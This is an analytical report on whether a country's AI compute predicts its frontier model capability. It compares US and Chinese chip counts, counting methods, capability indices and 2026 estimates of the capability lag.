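# How well a country's compute predicts its frontier AI capability

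## What it would mean for compute to predict capability

Compute is processing capacity for AI work, supplied by thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Developers need it to build and run AI models. Chips are also easier to count than skill or ideas, so governments and analysts often judge a country's standing in AI by how many chips it has. They are assuming that a country's compute predicts its frontier capability, meaning how well its best models perform compared with the best in the world at the same date.

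The United States and China do not fit neatly with the assumption that compute predicts capability. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts American compute capacity at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. Yet Wang estimates that American laboratories are only six to nine months ahead. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured a lead of about eight months over DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate a bloc they label "G7+" as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but level with China in models. Whether this evidence refutes the assumption depends on what "predict" means, and it could mean at least four things.

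### Chips, training and use

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and a computer running it mostly multiplies and adds. AI chips do huge numbers of these operations at once. One arithmetic operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP, and manufacturers rate chips by how many they can do each second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, is rated at about 10¹⁵. Blablová and Rahman, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, consider data transfer crucial to performance too, since a chip does no work while it waits for numbers to arrive.

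Training is the process that sets the parameters. The developer passes a vast body of text and other data through the model and adjusts the parameters a little at each step, on thousands of linked chips, often for months. The training compute of a model is the total number of operations this takes:

number of chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running

Ten thousand H100s working at 40% of their rated speed for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A country's stock of chips affects this total only through the number that one developer gives to one training run. Some of the remaining chips run experiments, and a great many run finished models for users, where each answer takes very little compute but demand is continuous.

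RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, though it cannot make many products or serve a large market. RAND notes that even American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. A country with much less total compute can therefore match a rival's largest training run if it is willing to concentrate its compute on one run.

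A country's stock also mixes chips of different makes and ages. The think tank IFP finds that past generations of chips were used for frontier training for roughly four years. Analysts convert these chips into a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, which is the number of H100s with the same rated speed. RAND, for example, counts the roughly three million chip dies that Huawei obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as about one million H100s.

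Two countries with equal compute in H100-equivalents may not get equal work out of it, because the conversion leaves out some differences in hardware and software. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that newer hardware can improve at running models by much more than its rated speed suggests, so a count suited to training can mislead about capacity to run models. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese state research academy, said in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that domestic chips often use different software systems, and that developers lose time adapting their models to each.

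### Models that travel

Capability, the other side of the comparison, is measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In CAISI's PortBench, for instance, a model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. A capability index, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into one score.

Capability scores are given to models, which move across borders more easily than chips do. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro by running it on Nvidia chips in the cloud, and *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes the same practice in commercial use. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average in 2026. The gap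 was six to seven months in cybersecurity, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in October. Any country with a modest number of chips can thus use a model that is not far from the frontier. Countries differ far more in the best model they can build than in the best model they can use, and only the model they can build is much evidence of their own capability.

Distillation blurs even that distinction, because a developer who distils trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so gains some of the capability that someone else's compute produced. Wang credits distillation with helping Chinese engineers stay close behind for a while. Parrack goes further and argues that a lead is hardly a lead at all if a rival can remove it by distilling models, stealing parameters or copying methods. If they are right, China's scores partly reflect compute in the United States. The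 Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), argues that American companies are now trying to stop distillation, which would force their pursuers to rely on their own compute, data and methods. If the companies succeed, we can check this explanation, because a country's own chips should then predict its models' capability better in the coming years than they have so far.

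### Four claims

The most modest claim is that, of two countries, the one with more compute has the more capable top model. Lasting reversals would count against it, especially between countries whose compute stocks differ widely. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, which fits the claim. But that is only one pair of countries, and a random guess would be right half the time, so support has to come from many pairs, including countries in the middle of the range. The result can also depend on which test is used. According to China Daily, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top several times since early 2025, and each swap would be a small reversal.

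A stronger claim is that the size of the compute gap predicts the size of the capability gap. The first difficulty is that the size of the capability gap depends on how it is measured. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a set of hard science questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%; on PortBench they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI's combined scale puts the two models at 800 and 1,260 points. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so the American model's odds are about twelve times higher. The gap can therefore be given as six percentage points, 34 percentage points or a factor of twelve, and there is no particular reason to compare one of these, rather than another, with a ninefold advantage in chips.

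Anyone who makes this claim must therefore choose a scale for capability and propose a curve relating it to compute. The curve almost certainly flattens. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, but that this may make its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research does not divide neatly among parallel workers. On those figures, research speed grows with roughly the square root of compute. A flattening curve predicts a small capability gap beside a large compute gap, so finding one would not refute the claim. The claim would be weakened if pairs of countries with the same compute ratio had very different capability gaps, or if a single pair's compute ratio changed a good deal while its capability gap stayed the same.

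Measuring the gap in time avoids some of the trouble over units. The capability lag is the number of months since the world's best models first performed as well as a country's best model does now, and the claim would be that one can read this number off the compute ratio. The simplest version is easy to work out. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Suppose that a country's stock grows at the same rate and that capability depends on nothing else. A country with one-ninth of the leader's compute then needs

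ln 9 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 2.4 years

to reach the leader's present position, and a country with one-seventh needs 2.1 years. The measured lag is about eight months. Run backwards, the same arithmetic turns eight months into a compute ratio of only 1.8.

So the naive version overestimates the lag by a factor of three or more. Comparing individual laboratories reduces the error, but Parrack's ratio of 3.5 still gives a lag of about 16 months, twice the observed figure. Better training methods, distillation and a willingness to devote more of the available compute to one model could each explain some of the remaining discrepancy, though the arithmetic doesn't show how much. A looser version of the claim might still hold, in which compute affects the lag but doesn't fully determine it. Epoch AI's figures for the lag between Chinese and American models range from four to 14 months, with an average of seven,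 and a useful predictor would explain that variation over time. If the compute ratio widened for years while the lag stayed flat or shrank, that would be strong evidence against even the looser version.

Finally, compute may be necessary for frontier capability but not sufficient. David Feith argued in June 2026 testimony that it is necessary, because training larger models, running more experiments and deploying stronger systems all depend on vast quantities of advanced compute. If so, no country with few chips should have a frontier model. A country that buys many chips and produces no notable model would be evidence against the claim about order, but not against the claim that compute is necessary.

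One frontier model built on too little compute would refute the claim that compute is necessary for frontier capability, but only if the minimum had been stated beforehand. Otherwise, defenders of the claim could always lower the minimum to whatever that developer had. The minimum also changes over time, rising as the leaders train on more compute and falling as methods improve. It applies to all the compute a developer can use, wherever the machines are. Wang describes Chinese laboratories scrambling to rent or smuggle chips, and a count of hardware in China would miss whatever they rent abroad. Distillation suggests the claim has a further limit, since a developer may need a great deal of compute to reach a capability first but much less to reach it some months later.

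### Capability and the spread of AI

All four claims concern what a country can produce, which covers its best models, its research and its pool of researchers. A country can lead in one of these and trail in another. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026), a digest of the Stanford index, credits the United States with 50 notable models and China with 30, but reports that China leads in publications, with 41% of the top papers. A chip count that ranks the United States first would therefore match the order for models but not for papers.

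How widely an economy uses AI is separate from how capable its best models are. RAND thinks adoption may be the truer measure of leadership, and describes AI systems as virtual employees whose number depends directly on the chips available to run them. Parrack similarly argues that the United States could field about nine times as many AI workers as China even if the two countries' models were equally good. Compute may well predict adoption better than it predicts the quality of the best model, because twice the chips can run about twice as many copies, whereas a model needs to be trained only once. But firms and ministries also have to want the technology and know how to use it. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, described Chinese policymakers and industry as more focused on efficient models, adoption and uses in the physical world than on the race to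 the most advanced system. A country could succeed at all of these with middling models of its own, so its success would not be evidence for or against a link between compute and frontier capability.

### Correlation and effect

Suppose that compute and capability rose together across many countries. An analyst could use that pattern to guess an unfamiliar country's capability from its compute, without knowing what caused the pattern. A finance minister deciding whether to buy 50,000 chips would need to know how much the purchase would change capability, and the pattern might be mostly due to other factors.

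Wealth is the obvious alternative explanation for a link between compute and capability. Rich countries can afford data centres, but also universities, salaries and years of unprofitable research. More money would therefore help a laboratory even if its number of chips stayed the same. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the constraints on Chinese laboratories to limited capital as well as American export controls. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

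Existing technology firms also complicate the link between compute and capability. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts how High-Flyer, the investment company behind DeepSeek, built up its chips for financial modelling. Only four other companies in China held so many at the time, all of them major technology companies. Such firms have engineers, data, customers and experience of running large computer systems, any of which might produce good models. Where they hold much of a country's compute, its chip count partly reflects how many such firms it has.

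Capability can also increase compute, since good models earn revenue that buys chips. Talent is the hardest factor to account for. Wang observes that American salaries and access to much more compute draw researchers from China, so talent is partly a separate cause of good models and partly a result of having chips. Comparing only countries with equal talent therefore removes some of the real effect of compute along with the distortion from talent, while ignoring talent overstates the effect of compute.

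Comparing countries of similar wealth and industry would help, but few countries have trained a frontier model, so there are few to compare. Better evidence comes from cases where the supply of chips changed for reasons unrelated to a country's own strength in AI, such as when a foreign government withholds them. The export controls on China come closest, but even they cannot fully isolate the effect of compute, because the laboratories that lost chips were also short of capital and still had their engineers and access to the outputs of American models.

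## How a country's computing power is counted

Testing any of these claims requires a figure for each country's compute, and published figures differ a good deal, partly because they use different definitions. A country's compute holdings, meaning its stock of AI chips, can be the chips located in the country, the chips its firms own, or the chips its firms can use, including any they rent abroad. If a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre from a Singaporean owner, those chips count towards Malaysia's total by location, Singapore's by ownership, and China's by use.

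Counting is also difficult because few owners publish how many chips they have. Analysts have to work from records such as data centre announcements, chipmakers' accounts and customs declarations, each of which misses different chips.

### Lists of known clusters

A cluster is a group of linked chips that can work on one job. Epoch AI keeps a list of clusters, compiled from official announcements and press coverage, with each one's location, owner, chips and speed. In May 2025 the United States had 74.5% of the computing power on the list, 5.3 times China's 14.1% (15% in Epoch's summary). The European Union had 4.8%, Norway 1.8% and Japan 1.4%.

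But these are shares of Epoch's list, which in March 2025 held only 10–20% of the world's AI compute. The omissions can distort countries' shares because coverage varies greatly by type of chip. Epoch estimates that it has found 20–37% of Nvidia's H100s, less than 4% of the TPUs that Google designs for itself, almost none of the chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design, and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. The missing Google and Amazon chips are probably mostly in the United States, so their absence lowers the American share, while the absence of China-market chips lowers the Chinese share.

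Epoch warns that a country's share could easily be wrong by five percentage points or more. An error of that size matters little for the United States, but it means that China's share could be anywhere from 9% to 19%, and that the United States could have four to eight times as much computing power as China. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure.

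Satellite images can fill some of the gaps. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) combined satellite images with public documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centres in China. They estimate that it has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment and about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. These estimates are good evidence about one site but weaker evidence about the whole country, because China could have many medium-sized sites or few.

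### Chip ownership

Another method is to estimate how many chips were sold and then work out who bought them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how to estimate sales from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' research and press reports. Epoch then uses disclosures and outside estimates to assign the chips to owners. This method includes the Google and Amazon chips that the cluster list mostly omits.

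Chinese firms own just over 5% of the world's AI compute on this count. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Their 2025 share was at least 13 times that of all Chinese firms combined.

Epoch AI counts computing power by owner, but most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. According to Epoch's notes on a data centre in Abilene, Texas, Oracle leases the machines to Microsoft, which rents them to OpenAI. All three companies are American, so the national total is the same whichever one is counted as the owner. But when a Chinese developer rents from a foreign owner, counting by owner excludes that compute from China's total.

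Chinese ownership is also harder to trace. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, point out that China's largest data-centre tenant files no American annual report and that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. American cloud companies publish their spending every quarter. An ownership count is therefore more likely to miss a Chinese chip than an American one, which may partly explain why Epoch's customs-based estimate of China's share is about twice as high.

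### Customs records

Epoch released that estimate in October 2026. It combined customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, and estimated that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The ratio of 7.2 is close to the "roughly seven times" that Wang gives in Freedom Frequency. Customs data can capture imported servers even when their buyers disclose nothing, because the servers have to cross a border.

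One disadvantage of customs records is that traders can lie. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A count based on Malaysia's export records would miss most of the trade that appears in China's import records. Customs records also don't show who uses a server after it clears customs, or whether someone later moves it without declaring it.

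The Malaysian mismatch is also measured in money, so converting it to a number of chips requires a price. In November 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million a server, five to six times the American price. At such a markup, a given sum buys only a fifth or a sixth as many chips as it would at American prices.

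These counts go out of date quickly. If the world's stock has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for new capacity, about three-quarters of the compute that existed in November 2026 was sold after May 2025. Some of the difference between the cluster list's ratio of 5.3 and the customs ratio of 7.2 could therefore be a real change, but the two methods are too different to show how much of it is.

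### How the definition changes the ratio

When methods are compared, it is hard to separate differences in definition from differences in data. The effect of the definition is easier to see in Pilz and Khan's December 2026 report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), which gives several ratios for the same date. They put the American lead at the end of 2026 at about 11 to one by location and 8.1 to one by the user's home country.

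The difference between these two ratios gives a rough idea of how much compute Chinese firms use abroad. Dividing one by the other gives

Chinese use ÷ compute in China = (11 ÷ 8.1) × (American use ÷ compute in the United States)

If American firms use about as much compute as the United States contains, the last term is 1, and Chinese firms use about 1.36 times as much as China contains. They would then get an additional 36% from abroad, net of what foreign firms use in China. But American firms also use data centres overseas. If they used 10% more compute than the United States contains, the figure for Chinese firms would rise to 49%. Rented capacity is therefore probably equal to a third to a half of what is installed in China, which is too much to leave out of an assessment of Chinese developers.

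Pilz and Khan also compare the top five developers of each country. The American five have about 10 times as much compute as the Chinese five by processing speed, but only 6.2 times as much by memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips move data between memory and processor. The Chinese developers therefore have about 1.6 times as much bandwidth per unit of rated speed as the American ones. One likely reason is that Nvidia could legally sell them the H20, a chip designed to stay within American limits on speed. The H20 has only about 15% of an H100's rated speed but slightly more bandwidth.

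Whether processing speed or memory bandwidth is the better measure depends on the work. A chip that is training a model uses each number it fetches in many calculations, so processing speed is often the limit. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the parameters from memory repeatedly and does relatively little arithmetic each time, so bandwidth is often the limit. A ratio based on processing speed is therefore more relevant to the size of training runs, and it may exaggerate the American advantage in serving users.

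The uncertainty in the data is larger than any of these differences in definition. Pilz and Khan estimate the ratio at 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 6 and 18. Wang's seven and Parrack's nine both fall within that range. The upper end of the range is three times the lower, while the highest of their four central estimates is only 1.8 times the lowest.

Even so, counting errors alone can't explain why the simple arithmetic overestimates China's capability lag. A ratio of 6, the low end of the interval, would still imply a lag of about two years, roughly three times the observed lag.

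### Smuggled, rented, idle and overrated chips

Analysts have studied smuggled chips more than any other unknown. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Epoch relies heavily on public indictments and journalists' investigations for evidence of chips diverted from other countries. Its estimate is somewhat higher than those of the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, though each median lies well within the others' ranges.

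Epoch's median estimate is that China has 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which it considers roughly a third of the country's total compute. That implies a total of about two million, of which 1.3 million were made in China or bought legally. Using the ends of Epoch's range instead of the median gives a total of between 1.6 and 2.9 million. If the American lead is 10 to one at the median, it is about 12 to one at the low end of the smuggling estimate and seven to one at the high end. Uncertainty about smuggling alone can therefore account for much of the spread in published ratios.

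More recent evidence favours the upper half of the range. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Epoch's cluster list puts the power use of 100,000 H100s at about 143 megawatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power just over a million of them. If the chips were all newer, more efficient GB200s, the same power would run about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. However, the two estimates may cover different periods. Epoch's stops at the end of 2025, and the servers Ferreira describes show that the trade continued long after that.

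Epoch's estimate excludes compute that Chinese customers rent in other countries. American rules generally allow such rentals, subject to screening of the customer and the use. In practice, compute rented abroad can be hard to separate from compute in China. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based operator that rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. Investigators have examined whether its chips reached China, and the company denies that they did. If a chip moves from a rented rack in South-East Asia to a data centre in Shenzhen, China's total by location rises, but its total by user stays the same if a Chinese firm was already using the chip. A count by user is therefore less sensitive to smuggling, and it is also more relevant to predicting what Chinese developers can train.

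The number of idle chips is much harder to estimate. Reports about China often cite high vacancy rates in data centres, but vacancy refers to space without tenants, not to installed chips that are unused. Everlyn and colleagues dismiss the idea that China's data centres are empty as a lazy assumption, and note that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Counting building by building, they put China's data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and the United States' at 56. That is an American lead of only 2.3 to one, but it is a poor guide to the number of AI chips because it includes data centres of every kind, even those that store files or run websites. If a fifth of China's AI chips were idle and all of America's were in use, a 10-to-one American lead in installed chips would be a 12.5-to-one lead in chips in use.

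The rated speed of Chinese-made chips may overstate the work they do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that, by rated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of compute in China after a pause in official Nvidia exports, but it notes that rated speed may not reflect real performance. Blablová and Rahman find that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely primarily on Nvidia chips. Chinese developers would have little reason to prefer scarce, expensive foreign chips if domestic chips of the same rated speed did the same work.

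This error could be large, but its size is uncertain. RAND estimated that the dies Huawei obtained from TSMC were equivalent to about a million H100s. If Huawei chips made up a million of China's two million H100-equivalents and delivered only half their rated performance, China's effective total would fall to 1.5 million, and a 10-to-one American lead would become about 13 to one. This error overstates China's compute, whereas counting only legally installed chips understates it by leaving out smuggled chips and rented capacity.

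Some comparisons measure chip production instead of holdings. Feith quotes IFP estimates that the United States will produce about 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. (A B300 is a recent Nvidia chip, which Epoch's list treats as 2.5 H100s.) The American figure is between 43 and 111 times the Chinese one. This ratio is useful for judging how far China could replace Nvidia if imports stopped. It would overstate the American lead in present holdings several times over, because China also holds many foreign chips and chips it made in earlier years.

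### How the United Arab Emirates came second

A much larger error has circulated in rankings of countries. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, behind the United States with 39.7 million. China is seventh with 400,000. Voronoi (2025) repeated these figures as computing power that countries already had.

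The ranking uses Epoch's cluster list, which includes planned clusters as well as existing ones. Four entries account for about 22.8 million of the Emirati total, and Epoch marks every one of them as planned:

| Cluster | Expected date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US campus, Abu Dhabi, phase 2 | 2030 | 20 million |
| Stargate UAE, phase 2 | 2029 | 2.5 million |
| Stargate UAE, phase 1 | 2026 | 250,000 |
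| G42 and Microsoft cluster | Third quarter of 2025 | 55,000 |

Nearly 99% of the compute behind the United Arab Emirates' second-place ranking did not exist when Epoch compiled the entries. Epoch describes the largest figure as a very rough estimate, based on the stated power capacity and completion year. The total also counts some future machines twice, because it adds the one-gigawatt Stargate project to the planned five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus that includes it.

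TRG Datacenters' figures for the Emirates imply that each of the country's 188,000 chips is equivalent to about 123 H100s, but Epoch's list rates the newest Nvidia chips at 2.5. The implied value is so high because the largest planned projects have a power capacity but no chip count, so they add to the compute total but not the chip total. South Korea ranks fourth for the same reason. Almost all of its 5.1 million H100-equivalents come from one three-gigawatt cluster planned for 2028.

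Even the American figure depends heavily on planned capacity. About 20 million of its 39.7 million H100-equivalents belong to one Meta campus that Epoch marks as unlikely and describes as a rumour.

China ranks seventh mainly because of the opposite problem, undercounting. Epoch's data cover Chinese clusters poorly, and Chinese plans are much less visible than the announcements of the Gulf states. Voronoi attributes the low total to older processors, which may lower it somewhat but are a less important reason than the poor coverage. The ranking in effect compares what the Emirates intend to have in 2030 with the part of China's present compute that Epoch could find. Using it to test whether compute predicts capability would produce a false counterexample, in which China is far ahead of the Emirates in models but far behind in chips.

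Epoch's own May 2025 chart avoids the error by including only clusters with a known country, speed and date of first operation. This cuts the list from 728 clusters to 417 and removes those that are only planned. China is second on the chart. The United Arab Emirates is not in the top five, so its share must have been below Japan's 1.4%. The Federal Reserve's staff kept the planned clusters but charted them separately, and left China out of that chart because they knew too little about its plans.

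## How a country's frontier capability is measured

Estimates of capability disagree as much as counts of chips do. The newsletter post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put Kimi K3, released a day earlier by the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, about six weeks behind the American frontier on one index and about five months behind on another. Anyone comparing such a figure with a country's compute needs to know what the index measures, how the analyst turned scores into months, and which models the analyst left out.

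### Capability indices

No single benchmark can track the frontier for long. Once the best models solve nearly every task, their scores no longer distinguish them, and the weaker models all score zero on a much harder replacement. Developers also don't test all their models on the same benchmarks. Capability indices address these problems with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together.

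Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the version behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

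Suppose every α is 1 and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 73% on it, which implies a capability of about 1, because σ(1) = 0.73. Model A scores 27% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark must have a difficulty of 2, because σ(−1) = 0.27. Model B, tested only on the hard benchmark, scores 50%, so its capability is 2, one unit higher than model A's. The formula predicts that model B would score 88% on the easy benchmark.

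Real scores never fit this neatly, so Ho and colleagues used a computer to search for the values with the smallest total squared error across 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These data determine only the differences between models, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI's published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the American developer Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

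CAISI uses a simpler version that gives every task the same α, scores individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks, and weights each subject area equally.

Both versions assume that one number captures a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues concede is not true. They found that Anthropic's models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A country whose developers concentrate on programming would therefore place higher or lower in the index depending on the mix of tests. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also raise a statistical doubt in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* Exams for people usually have many candidates, whereas AI evaluations have a great many tasks but few models, and those models are similar in ability. CAISI fitted its scale to just 35 models.

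### Votes and weighted averages

The website Arena ranks models by user votes instead of benchmarks. Users see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. The Stanford index's much-quoted gap of 2.7% comes from these ratings. Caixin Global reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, 2.7% more than the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0.

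The American lead is about 40 points, enough to win 56% of votes. Expressing that lead as a percentage of the rating means little, because the ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model, the lead would shrink to 1.6%, but the predicted share of votes would not change.

CAISI's points are the same size but reflect the odds of solving a task, and by that measure Opus 4.6 was about 200 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of the difference comes from comparing different Chinese models, and some from voters judging only the answer they see. Two models can write equally pleasing answers even if only one could finish a long programming job.

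Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes a weighted average of each model's scores on nine benchmarks. RANE (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in July, slightly behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 objects that the company chooses the weights by hand and gives 58% of the total weight to agent tasks and short programming problems.

Weights like these can change which of two closely matched models ranks higher. If one model scores 60 on the favoured tasks and 40 on the rest, and another scores 50 and 52, the first has the higher weighted average, 51.6 to 50.8. With equal weights, the second leads by 51 to 50. An average also treats a rise from 90% to 95% as equal to a rise from 50% to 55%. On an item response scale, the first rise is nearly four times as large because the model halves its failure rate. Even so, scaling01 considers the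 average a good guide to everyday usefulness.

### Looking backward and looking forward

The capability lag is the time since the frontier reached the follower's current score, so it depends only on past results. A forward lag, the time until the follower reaches today's frontier, has to be forecast.

The backward lag is roughly the gap in points divided by the leader's past speed, and the forward lag is roughly the same gap divided by the follower's future speed. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead and has been gaining 18 points a year, while the follower will gain 12 a year. The backward lag is then 5.3 months and the forward lag is 8 months. The two lags are equal only when the leader's past speed matches the follower's future speed.

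scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's lag in two ways. K3's estimated score on Epoch's scale was 155.5, between the scores of two models that OpenAI released 5.3 and 4.4 months before K3. scaling01's trend lines also project that Chinese models will reach 161, the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, in March 2027. That is 11 months after Anthropic launched Mythos and just under eight months after Moonshot released K3. Even 11 months is less than half of the two years or more that the simple arithmetic from national compute predicted.

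The backward lag also depends on the day it is measured. It grows by a day every day until Chinese developers release a stronger model, and then it drops. An estimate made on release day therefore measures the lag at a low point. Epoch's average of seven months covers every day from 2023 to December 2025, including the long waits for a stronger model. The lag reached its maximum of 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

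Analysts also have to decide when two models count as equally capable, since every score has a margin of error. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and refitted the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier frontier model if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the fits. Under this generous rule, open-weight models lagged by four months on average. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate raises the average lag to six months. The choice of rule affects estimates of China's lag because nearly all its leading models are open-weight.

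### Estimates for 2026

CAISI published a second estimate two months after its study of DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. In cybersecurity alone, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which implies a lag of four months.

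Kimi K3 followed in July, and commentators disagreed about how far it trailed US models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lag by six to eight months. The blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that it was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

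The autumn estimates come with less detail about their methods. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June. By October it was about 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, according to the state-run China Daily. Converting these percentages into months would require knowing how fast the frontier moves on the same scale. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, judged the lag to be two to three months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

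| Date | Source | Basis | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–25 | Epoch AI | Epoch index, average over all days | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| March 2026 | Caixin Global | Arena votes | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 16 benchmarks | 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, 15 benchmarks | 6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis average | 1.2–1.6 months |
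| October 2026 | China Daily | Zhang's judgement | 2–3 months |

Several of these figures conflict less than they seem to. The 90% interval for K3's score on Epoch's scale runs from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch's scores from May, the lower end matches a model that OpenAI released in December 2025, and the upper end matches one from April 2026. K3's lag could therefore be between three and seven months, a range that includes thezvi's guess and CAISI's result for GLM-5.2. The figure from Artificial Analysis falls outside that range, probably because the average gives so much weight to the kinds of task K3 does best.

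### The dispute over CAISI's method

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The choice of tests explains most of the difference. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on one of the two science benchmarks. It trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points on PortBench, on a set of cybersecurity challenges, and on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

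Those three tests have so much influence because the mathematics tests barely separate strong models any more. On one of them, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, a difference of one problem out of 30. But PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are fair or typical. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's cybersecurity score from only some of the challenges.

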